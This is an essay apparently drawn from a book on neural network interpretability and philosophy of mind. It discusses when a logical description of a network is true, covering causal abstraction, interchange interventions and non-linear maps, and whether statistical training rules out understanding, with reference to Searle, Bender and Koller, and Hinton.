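The cipher experiments suggest a further test, which is to restate a theorem with unusual names and notation, leaving the structure of its proof unchanged, and compare how often the model proves each version. If the success rate stayed the same, that would support the view that the model works with the structure of the problem. If it fell, familiarity with the usual names and notation would explain part of the model's success, even though Lean had accepted every proof counted as a success.

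## When a logical description of a network is true

Restating a theorem in unfamiliar notation can show how a model proves it only if there is a fact about which method the model uses. An old argument in philosophy suggests there may be no such fact, because we can describe a system as running any program if we are free to label its states however we like.

### A rock that runs every program

Hilary Putnam gave a detailed version of this argument in 1988, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains and criticises. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, and we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from outside keeps disturbing it. We can therefore label all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and the rest "B". Under these labels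 the rock goes through ABABABA, as the machine does. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecule movements in it matches the program's structure.

A person can make even an untrained neural network appear to compute XOR by choosing labels to fit. They give the network the four XOR inputs, record its hidden activities, and label the activities for 01 and 10 "true" and the other two "false". The labels follow XOR only because the person who chose them already knew XOR.

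Chalmers's main reply is that the labels must also be right about what the system would have done in other circumstances. The machine goes from A to B however it came to be in A. Putnam's labels cover only what the rock did in those seven minutes, and a slight change in its surroundings might have sent it into a state with no label. A system that implements the machine also needs any transitions that the machine doesn't make on a particular run.

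However, Chalmers found that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which steps reliably through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. He proved that for any machine that takes no input, we can label the combinations of clock state and dial setting so that all the machine's transitions hold. He then developed a stricter account of implementation. We can test a logical description of a neural network more strictly than one of a rock, because the network takes inputs and has many units that we can change one at a time.

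Searle accepted that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. He thought the deeper problem was that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 1 rather than a 0. If we swap the labels 0 and 1 everywhere in the XOR network, the OR unit becomes an AND, the NAND becomes a NOR, and the whole network checks whether its inputs are equal. He is right that we choose the labels, but once we have chosen them, it isn't up to us whether changing a unit has the effect our description predicts.

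### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues apply this idea to neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). We start by writing the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. We then match each variable to its own part of the network and specify which activities stand for which values. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if it passes the following test:

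A logical description of a network is true when setting a variable in the described algorithm to some value always gives the same result as setting the matching part of the network to the matching activity.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input (the base) but replace the activity of one part with its activity on another input (the source). They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers. The percentage of cases where the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the abstraction is exact if this accuracy is 100% and approximate otherwise, and in practice work on large language models aims for approximate abstraction.

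XOR has at least two natural descriptions. One is "at least one input is on, but not both", which uses OR and NAND. The other is "the first input is on and the second is off, or the reverse". They agree on all four input combinations, so a network's behaviour can't show which one it implements.

We can test them on the hand-set network with an OR unit and a NAND unit, using 11 as the base and 00 as the source. Under the second description, both intermediate statements ("first on, second off" and "second on, first off") are false for both inputs. Copying either statement's value from one input to the other should therefore change nothing, whichever unit we match it to.

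| Activity copied from 00 into 11 | Hidden units afterwards | "OR and NAND" predicts | "One and not the other" predicts | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR unit | off, off | 0 | 0 | 0.00000 |
| NAND unit | on, on | 1 | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Both units | off, on | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 |

Copying the NAND unit's activity turns the output on, so the second description is false of this network's hidden units. It would be true of a network in which one hidden unit has weights 20 and −20, the other has −20 and 20, both have a bias of −10, and the output unit computes OR. Neither hidden unit turns on for 00 or 11, so copying a unit's activity from one of those inputs to the other leaves the output off.

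No input produces the top row of the table, where the OR unit and the NAND unit are both off, because both inputs would have to be off and on at once. From ordinary runs alone, we therefore can't tell whether the output unit computes AND or checks whether the two hidden units agree. If it checked for agreement, it would output 1 when both are off. It outputs 0, so it computes AND.

### Several circuits in one network

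More than one description of a network may pass these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could search through the possible explanations systematically. Their first example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

They first looked for circuits by trying every way of deleting units and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR. They then tried to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, and often more than one gate fit. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, so that its activity is 0, 1 or 2. We can read it as an OR by counting 1 and 2 as true, or as an AND by counting only 2 as true. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings in total.

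Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that matched its variables under interchange interventions. XOR has 56 suitable formulas of up to three layers of gates. The researchers tested only two of them on this network and found 159 matches with 100% accuracy, including some for each formula.

The problem got worse in bigger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

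These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. For example, if a network has two OR units but needs only one, we can delete either and the rest will still work. That gives two circuits, but a complete description of the network would include both units. The finding that two different formulas matched one network perfectly is harder to dismiss.

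One response is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts what the network does and helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Another response is to use a stricter test, such as the full theory of causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. Méloux and colleagues think preferring the smallest circuit wouldn't be enough, because it is hard to see why one extra unit should make an explanation false.

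However many circuits a network has, the smallest set of components that carries a given variable has a single size. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this size in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They counted a set as carrying the variable if replacing its activity with its activity on another input changed the answer as predicted more often than some threshold, such as 90% of the time. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track the parity of a string read one bit at a time. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

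They also worked out what it costs to establish such a claim:

minimum average number of trials = log(1/α) / D

Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and D is the information each trial provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. At a risk of 5%, log(1/α) is about 3, so at least 300 trials are needed if D is 0.01. If two networks give the same output for every input, D is zero for any experiment that observes only behaviour, and no number of trials can tell them apart. For circuits, the number of trials needed grows as the inverse square of the difference between the best set's success rate and the threshold.

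He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 circuit claims they tested in seven language models, so exact claims about circuits are possible even when a network has many of them. But these claims are about which components are sufficient at a chosen threshold, and a sufficient set of attention heads could still compute the answer in more than one way. The size of the set depends on the threshold and can also change during training. In one language model, at a threshold of 95%, it went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training.

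### When the map does the logic

Causal abstraction as described so far gives each variable its own units, but trained networks often spread a variable over many units, as the modular addition network does with its sines and cosines. Researchers therefore use a reversible map to turn a layer's activities into an equally long list of new numbers, and match the variables to those numbers. The map is usually linear, roughly a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

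Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if the map can be anything:

For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some map makes the algorithm match the network under every interchange intervention.

A logical description of a network is true under fairly weak conditions. It must be possible to list the inputs, every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and every layer must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

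The XOR network shows how such a map can make a false description pass the test. In the hand-set version, the hidden activities for 01 and 10 are identical, so no map can recover "first on, second off" from them, and the condition about preserving information fails. But if we change the OR unit's weight on the first input from 20 to 20.1, its activity becomes about 0.000004 higher for 10 than for 01. The network makes no real use of this difference, but a complicated enough map can use it to tell the two inputs apart, and can then send the hidden layer to whatever state gives the answer that the algorithm requires. The network would then pass the test because the map performs the logic that the description attributes to the network.

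Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn maps like this. Their main test with language models used sentences that name two people, one of whom gives something to the other. The model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The map was a small reversible neural network, which they trained on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

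The map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also found the algorithm, though less accurately, in the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task. A map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout the largest model's training, even though that model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely.

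Given these results, a simple check is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search works just as well there, its success isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Testing a map on new cases can also show that it is bad. When the test sentences used names that the map hadn't been trained on, its accuracy was low, so it had apparently learned about particular names. But some of the complicated maps did work on new data from the same distribution, so a fair test needs new cases from a different distribution.

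Allowing only linear maps prevents the map from doing much of the computation itself. No weighted sum of two raw inputs has any covariance with XOR, so if XOR appears along one direction of a later layer, the network has done some of the computation. But linear maps can miss things that a network doesn't arrange along straight lines. The modular addition network, for example, represents a number as an angle, which is not a weighted sum of activities. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and recommend deciding case by case.

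### Real patterns

If we count the map as part of the description, a complicated map makes the description long. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used description length to decide whether a pattern is real. His main question was whether people really have beliefs, but he started with a picture made of 900 black and white dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars, we can describe it much more briefly as ten identical rows, each alternating ten black dots with ten white ones. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

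The pattern can still exist when some dots are the wrong colour. If 1% are wrong, an efficient code needs about 73 bits to record the exceptions. At 25% it needs about 730 bits, which is still a small saving. At 50% it needs all 900 bits, and there is no pattern left.

Dennett argues that we can't shorten a picture's description just by naming the picture "F" and sending the name, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures. Putnam's labels for the rock have the same defect. They amount to a list of what the rock did, which grows every minute. They also don't help us predict the rock, because we have to see its next state before we can label it. For a similar reason, researchers who tried to read variables out of networks proposed counting the length of their maps, though Sutter and colleagues say this was one of several remedies and none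 settled the debate.

By this standard, a logical description of XOR saves almost no space, since the whole table of answers takes only four bits. But for addition modulo 113, a list of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line. If a network got 1% of the sums wrong, listing the errors would add about 2,600 bits, and the description would still be around 30 times shorter than the full list.

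A higher-level description can also save a lot of calculation. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Patterns such as "gliders" move across the grid, and in principle one can build a computer out of them, using about ten trillion cells. If that computer plays chess, someone who knows chess can guess its next move, while someone who knows only the rule for cells has to update trillions of them repeatedly. The guess may be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but Dennett thinks saving so much work can be worth some errors.

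How many errors are tolerable depends on their consequences. Dennett imagines two people who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated one that also predicts some of what Jones regards as noise. Both can get rich, and Jones may even do better because he can place more bets. Dennett considers both patterns real. He also thinks two people could describe one machine as different programs that sometimes make errors, and disagree about which outputs are the errors, with no fact to settle which program it is.

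That conclusion is plausible if outputs are the only evidence. One person could describe Llama3-8B as doing arithmetic with some noise, and another as combining rough hints about the answer. But the second description also predicts what happens when researchers switch off the units for one hint, and experiments largely confirmed those predictions. Dennett thought it could be rational to ignore how a pattern was produced. He showed that similar black bars can come from printing bars and adding noise, or from starting with a blur and letting neighbouring dots repeatedly take the majority colour. So his standard can justify the claim that a network's answers follow a rule, but researchers need interventions to show that the network gets them by particular steps.

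### The same tests for statistics

Statistical descriptions can be as uninformative as logical ones. We can say that even an exact calculator "models a distribution", and we can describe any network as comparing new inputs with old ones if we can choose any measure of similarity.

The length of a description matters here too. Nguyen's counting rules matched a transformer best when he picked the rule after seeing each answer. Picking one rule out of 300, for example, takes about 8 bits per token, and those bits add to the length of the description. Choosing the rule in advance avoids adding those bits, but the match is then less close.

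Statistical descriptions can also pass tests based on intervention. Belrose and colleagues used edited images to test the description "this network classifies by averages and pairwise statistics". By that test, it was roughly true of networks early in training and mostly false of the finished ones, even though the loss and the learning rule stayed the same throughout. The cipher experiments changed only how probable the answer was, and the results supported a description based on familiarity.

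### What "emergent" adds

People often call an ability of a large network emergent when it belongs to the whole network and has no apparent source. Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that language models' abilities are genuinely emergent, like some properties studied in physics, chemistry and biology. He thinks they come from many simple units acting together and can't be reduced to what the units do individually.

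Such abilities belong to the network as a whole. The XOR network computes XOR, although neither of its hidden units does. This is a modest claim, because anyone can derive the network's behaviour from its nine weights and biases in a few lines of arithmetic.

Havlík also makes the stronger claim that nobody can analytically derive the large-scale behaviour of these systems from the activity of their neurons. This fairly describes large language models today, but not every trained network, since Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activities how their network adds. The Game of Life shows that a higher-level description can be useful without being irreducible. Gliders follow entirely from the rule for single cells, but we can still make predictions more easily by talking about gliders.

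A sudden jump in performance is weak evidence for emergence, because it can depend on what we measure. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a ten-digit answer right rises steadily from 70% to 95%, and that errors in different digits are independent. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 3% to 60%. The choice of measure therefore affects whether there is a jump to explain, though Havlík thinks that debates about such measures miss what emergence is. In the modular addition network, test accuracy did jump, but the circuit behind it had been forming for thousands of epochs.

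Havlík's evidence includes a finding that changing a single starting weight by about 10^−10 can affect a network as much as choosing all its starting weights again at random. This makes the final weights very hard to predict, but it doesn't make the network's abilities as hard to predict. The 30 recurrent networks that learned parity had circuits of different sizes, but "it computes parity" was true of all of them on the strings tested. Someone who knew how the first 29 had turned out could have predicted the last one's accuracy with some confidence, but would still have had to look inside it to find its circuit.

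## Whether a statistical description rules out understanding

People who call a language model "just statistics" usually mean that it doesn't understand what it writes. Their argument has four steps:

1. Engineers trained the network to fit statistics.
2. So the network only fits statistics.
3. Whatever only fits statistics doesn't understand.
4. So the network doesn't understand.

Step 1 is true of any network trained to minimise cross-entropy, because doing so fits a statistical model. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3. The move from step 1 to step 2 is doubtful, and so is step 3.

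### From the training to the network

The move from 1 to 2 infers what a system does from how people made it. The same reasoning fails for brains. When a child learns to read, the connections between her neurons change in strength, but a complete theory of those changes wouldn't tell us whether she sounds words out or recognises them whole. Similarly, natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners reproduce, but brains also do other things, such as mathematics.

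The inference from statistical training to a lack of understanding is valid only if a system trained to fit statistics can't acquire any other kind of processing. The modular addition network is a counterexample to this, because it applies a rule for addition to pairs of numbers it never saw in training. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue more generally, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, that we can infer little from a language model's training objective about how the model meets it.

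The phrase "fits statistics" also changes meaning between steps 1 and 3. In step 1 it describes the goal of training, but step 3 is plausible only if the phrase means something like answering from familiarity or looking up stored answers.

### From the units to the whole

We can't conclude that a neural network lacks understanding just because each of its units only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function. This common variant of the argument would also imply that no brain understands English, because no single neuron does.

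Geoffrey Hinton, who co-wrote the 1986 papers on backpropagation, describes a similar fact about memory in On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*. The psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered how to do things. Hinton adds that our brain cells keep dying, but we don't lose one memory with each cell.

This argument relies on the unstated premise that a whole can't have an ability that none of its parts has, and the XOR network is a counterexample. If the premise were restricted to understanding, it would imply that brains don't understand either. A critic might reply that understanding depends on biological properties that neurons have and artificial units lack. This may be right, but it is an argument from biology, and it would apply equally to a machine that used no statistics.

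None of this shows that networks understand. Whether a collection of simple parts has an ability depends on how the parts work together. A dish of neurons, for example, doesn't understand English, although a brain made of neurons can.

### Can a curve fitter understand?

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, accepts that neural networks are literally curve fitters. Many modern networks use units that output the weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each, so its output is a surface of flat pieces joined at the edges. Freeborn trained a network with 697 adjustable numbers to reproduce a landscape with a peak and a crater, and the flat pieces were visible in the result.

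He nevertheless rejects step 3. On his account, a system understands some property of a target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in the target, has a stable connection to it, and supports reliable predictions. He uses Dennett's test for a real pattern, which requires a description shorter than the data. A network that has only memorised its data has found no such description, so it doesn't understand. He also holds that understanding comes in degrees and that a curve fitter can have some.

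A short description isn't enough for understanding, though, since a file-compression program can shorten a novel without understanding it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats compression as a by-product of understanding rather than the same thing. On its account, someone who understands a subject has a mental model that predicts many facts about it, so they don't need to store those facts separately.

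The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a more specific reason to doubt curve fitting. He distinguished three kinds of question: what we should expect given what we observe, what would happen if we intervened, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. With a perfect fit to observations, we can answer only the first kind.

Suppose storms follow 80% of low barometer readings and 10% of high ones, and a quarter of the readings are low. Storms then follow 27.5% of all readings. If we push the needle down by hand, the chance of a storm stays at 27.5%, because barometers don't cause storms. A dial that controlled a storm machine could produce the same records, so we can't tell from the records alone which device we have. But turning that dial to "low" would raise the chance of a storm to 80%.

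Pearl is right about this, but the limit applies to every way of processing those records. A logician who had only the same percentages couldn't deduce the effect of moving the needle without adding a premise about causes. A statistical learner can sometimes get that causal information, because the text that language models train on includes reports of experiments and statements that barometers don't cause storms. Working out the effect of an intervention that nobody has described is harder, and the transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly but forces badly is a reason not to assume that a model can do it.

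### Form without meaning

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form, the text itself, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what someone intends to communicate with it. A system that only predicts strings receives the language but not the intent. More text wouldn't help, because it would only be more form.

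In a thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the replies, though it has never seen the things the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the deception works for small talk but fails when the islander asks for help against a bear.

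This argument is much better than the four steps above because it gives a reason why a certain kind of training should leave something out, and it doesn't depend on what the network's circuits look like.

One reply is that text can reveal much about the world that produced it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of every square from the network's internal activity. When they changed the activity that represented a disc's colour, the network chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Training on form alone had therefore produced internal activity that corresponds to the board and affects the network's moves.

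Bender and Koller could accept this and say that the correspondence is only structural. If the players had used coins instead of discs, or had imagined the whole game, the lists of moves and the resulting network could have been the same. Matching the structure of a board may be enough for meaning if meaning requires only internal states that track the right relations, but not if it requires a connection to particular objects or to someone's intentions. The two sides can agree on every fact about the network and still disagree about what meaning requires.

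Bender and Koller's argument is also limited to systems trained only on strings. Claude 3 Sonnet is a language model that also accepts images, and Anthropic researchers found an internal feature in it for the Golden Gate Bridge that responds to both pictures and descriptions in several languages. One can still ask whether training on pictures supplies the missing connection.

In 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, added that a language model works by haphazardly stitching together sequences of words from its training data, using information about which ones tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning". Bender, who quotes this passage in *Stochastic Parrots*, intended it to describe language models that generate text, and denies ever having said that AI in general is a stochastic parrot.

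The attention heads that track variables are evidence that language models do more than haphazard stitching. But they aren't evidence against the description's claim about meaning, because a system could handle words by precise rules and still have no connection to what the words refer to.

### The same problem for a logical machine

In a 1980 thought experiment, which Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* retells, Searle sits in a locked room and receives questions in Chinese, a language he can't read. He follows written rules for which symbols to send back in response to which others. His answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

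The rules in Searle's Chinese room needn't involve probabilities, so his argument, if it works, applies equally to a machine that only performs valid deductions. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar comparison in 1990 to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Even if every definition were exact, the learner would only get from symbols to other symbols. So a critic who relies on the argument from meaning can't also say that a network would understand if it used logic instead of statistics.

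The best-known answer to Searle is that he is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His critics think he would then contain a second system that does. They are right that we can't infer whether the room understands just from the man inside it, but this doesn't establish that it does.

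Nonzero argues that language models refute Searle's Chinese room argument. Their fluency alone can't refute it, since Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers would be fluent. Answering Searle effectively requires explaining what kind of internal processing would count as understanding, and why.

### Hinton and Gelman on autocomplete

Hinton argues that training a network to predict well forces it to understand. To be really good at predicting the next word, he says, "you have to understand what’s being said". The statistician Andrew Gelman quotes him in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”*.

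Suppose a story says that Ana left her key in a drawer and that Ben moved it to his coat while she was out. The next sentence begins "When she got home, Ana looked for her key in the". A network that tracks what Ana knows will predict "drawer", while one that tracks only the key's location may predict "coat".

Gelman replies from his own experience. In research meetings, someone's problem often reminds him of an earlier one, and he says whatever comes to mind. This helps his colleagues and takes little effort, like jogging. At some point he has to stop and reason step by step, which is more like running. He thinks Hinton overlooks this difference between associative and logical thinking, perhaps because Hinton is always concentrating. If people can produce good continuations with only shallow understanding, a chatbot's good continuations don't prove that its understanding is any deeper.

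Gelman's evidence is introspective, and one of his readers points out that careful reasoning might feel different without being a different process. Another mentions Herbert Simon's theory that practice turns chains of logical steps into quick associations. If Simon is right, Gelman's effortless remarks may depend on years of earlier reasoning.

A third reader objects to the words "the only way", which Hinton doesn't justify in the passage. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT doesn't understand could conclude from its good predictions that predicting well doesn't require understanding.

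Predicting text perfectly does not strictly require understanding it. A table that listed the right probabilities for every possible text would predict perfectly, and the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in 1981 as an example of intelligent behaviour without intelligence. But the table would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of just 20 tokens. Any real network that predicts well on new text must use a more compact method.

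This improves Hinton's argument but doesn't complete it, because many methods are shorter than a table of memorised answers. For example, the rough hints that Llama3-8B combines when it subtracts are far shorter. Pressure to predict well rules out pure memorisation, but we still have to find out what the network learned instead.

In an early 2023 interview with On the Media, Hinton distinguished intuitive thinking from explicit reasoning. Someone had asked ChatGPT to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, and it wrote that socks receive their inalienable rights from their manufacturer. Hinton took this as understanding by analogy, since a manufacturer is to socks what the creator is to people in the original. He called this intuitive thinking and said that the chatbots of the time were less good at explicit reasoning, as people are too. Gelman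 draws a similar line but mostly doesn't count what falls on the intuitive side as understanding, whereas Hinton does.

### Understanding as internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz try to make the question testable by tying understanding to mechanisms. They start from the idea that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that unites many descriptions of one thing, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature must also affect the output. When researchers raised it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge.
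- State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features that match the facts, such as one from Michael Jordan to basketball, or an up-to-date record of an Othello board.
- Principled understanding requires a compact circuit that replaces many memorised cases, as in the modular addition network.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) gives an example from medicine. Researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku about a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly abnormal liver tests. When asked which other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The researchers traced a path to this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can disturb vision, although the model could have reached it directly from associations between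 words. When they suppressed those features, the leading suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. This is good evidence about how the model reached one answer, but it doesn't show how the model handles other patients.

A circuit that serves many tasks supports a broader claim of understanding than a circuit that serves one. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 hidden units for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which later layers convert into February.

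But networks contain bad circuits as well as good ones. In one experiment, a model had a circuit that correctly distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones, but other mechanisms that responded to the arguments' content could outweigh it. The model was therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than one about apples being fruits. Such errors don't prove that a model lacks the relevant ability. Correct answers aren't proof of an ability either, since a version of GPT-2 trained to judge whether film reviews were favourable did well partly by relying on the names of actors.

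Queloz and Beckmann therefore say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it has a sound circuit, the case activates that circuit, the model applies it correctly, and the circuit controls the output. They call a circuit sound, roughly, if its states match the parts of the subject that matter for the task closely enough to give reliable answers. Several rough mechanisms can be sound in combination, like the two paths that add 36 and 59. So finding a crude heuristic doesn't by itself show that the model doesn't understand.

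On this account, understanding can be patchy in ways that would be odd in a person. GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. It then ended a third line with "soft" to rhyme with "out", and afterwards said correctly that these words don't rhyme. The researchers who reported this called it an illusion of understanding. Queloz and Beckmann think the model may have the knowledge but fail to use it when it writes, and that behaviour alone can't show whether it does. Freeborn calls such uneven competence "fractured". Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word because it suggests that something whole has broken, whereas parallel mechanisms can make a model more robust, since one may take over when another fails.

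Someone could accept all these findings and still refuse to call any of it understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply with the example of a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Knowing that the model matches patterns doesn't help her, because that is true whether the diagnosis is good or bad. She has to ask whether the model tracks the causes of the disease and whether it would still work on an unusual case. Philosophers ask these same questions about understanding, so she is using the concept even if she avoids the word.

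Queloz and Beckmann designed their definition of understanding to guide trust, and they are right that "statistical" is too coarse a description for that purpose. But a critic could call what they define reliability, and keep "understanding" for something that also involves meaning. Their definition answers the four-step argument, because a network trained on statistics can satisfy it. It doesn't answer Searle, who would deny that satisfying it is enough for understanding.

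*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a different objection, that methods matching circuits to everyday mental categories are too fragile, and recommends combining them with severe tests of behaviour in many contexts. The worry is reasonable, because whether a circuit is sound depends on what its states represent, and Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough map can easily find an algorithm in a network that never learned it. Tests on unfamiliar cases would help expose such mistakes.

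### Consciousness and moral status

Understanding in Queloz and Beckmann's sense doesn't imply consciousness, since their definition doesn't mention experience. Whether a network's organisation matters for consciousness depends on the theory. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, so any system with the right organisation would have it. Chalmers's work on the rock bears on this view, because if every rock ran every program, running the right program couldn't be what gives something a mind. Organisation also matters in global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when many processes in a system can use it at once. Searle thought consciousness depends on causal powers of brains that a program can't supply by itself.

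Even a functionalist would need to know more about how a network is organised than whether it is "statistics" or "logic". The first label covers both a table of word counts and a transformer with heads that track variables, and the second covers both the XOR network and a machine that proves theorems. People who base moral status on the capacity to suffer would need to know which states a system has, what those states do, and whether that is enough for experience.
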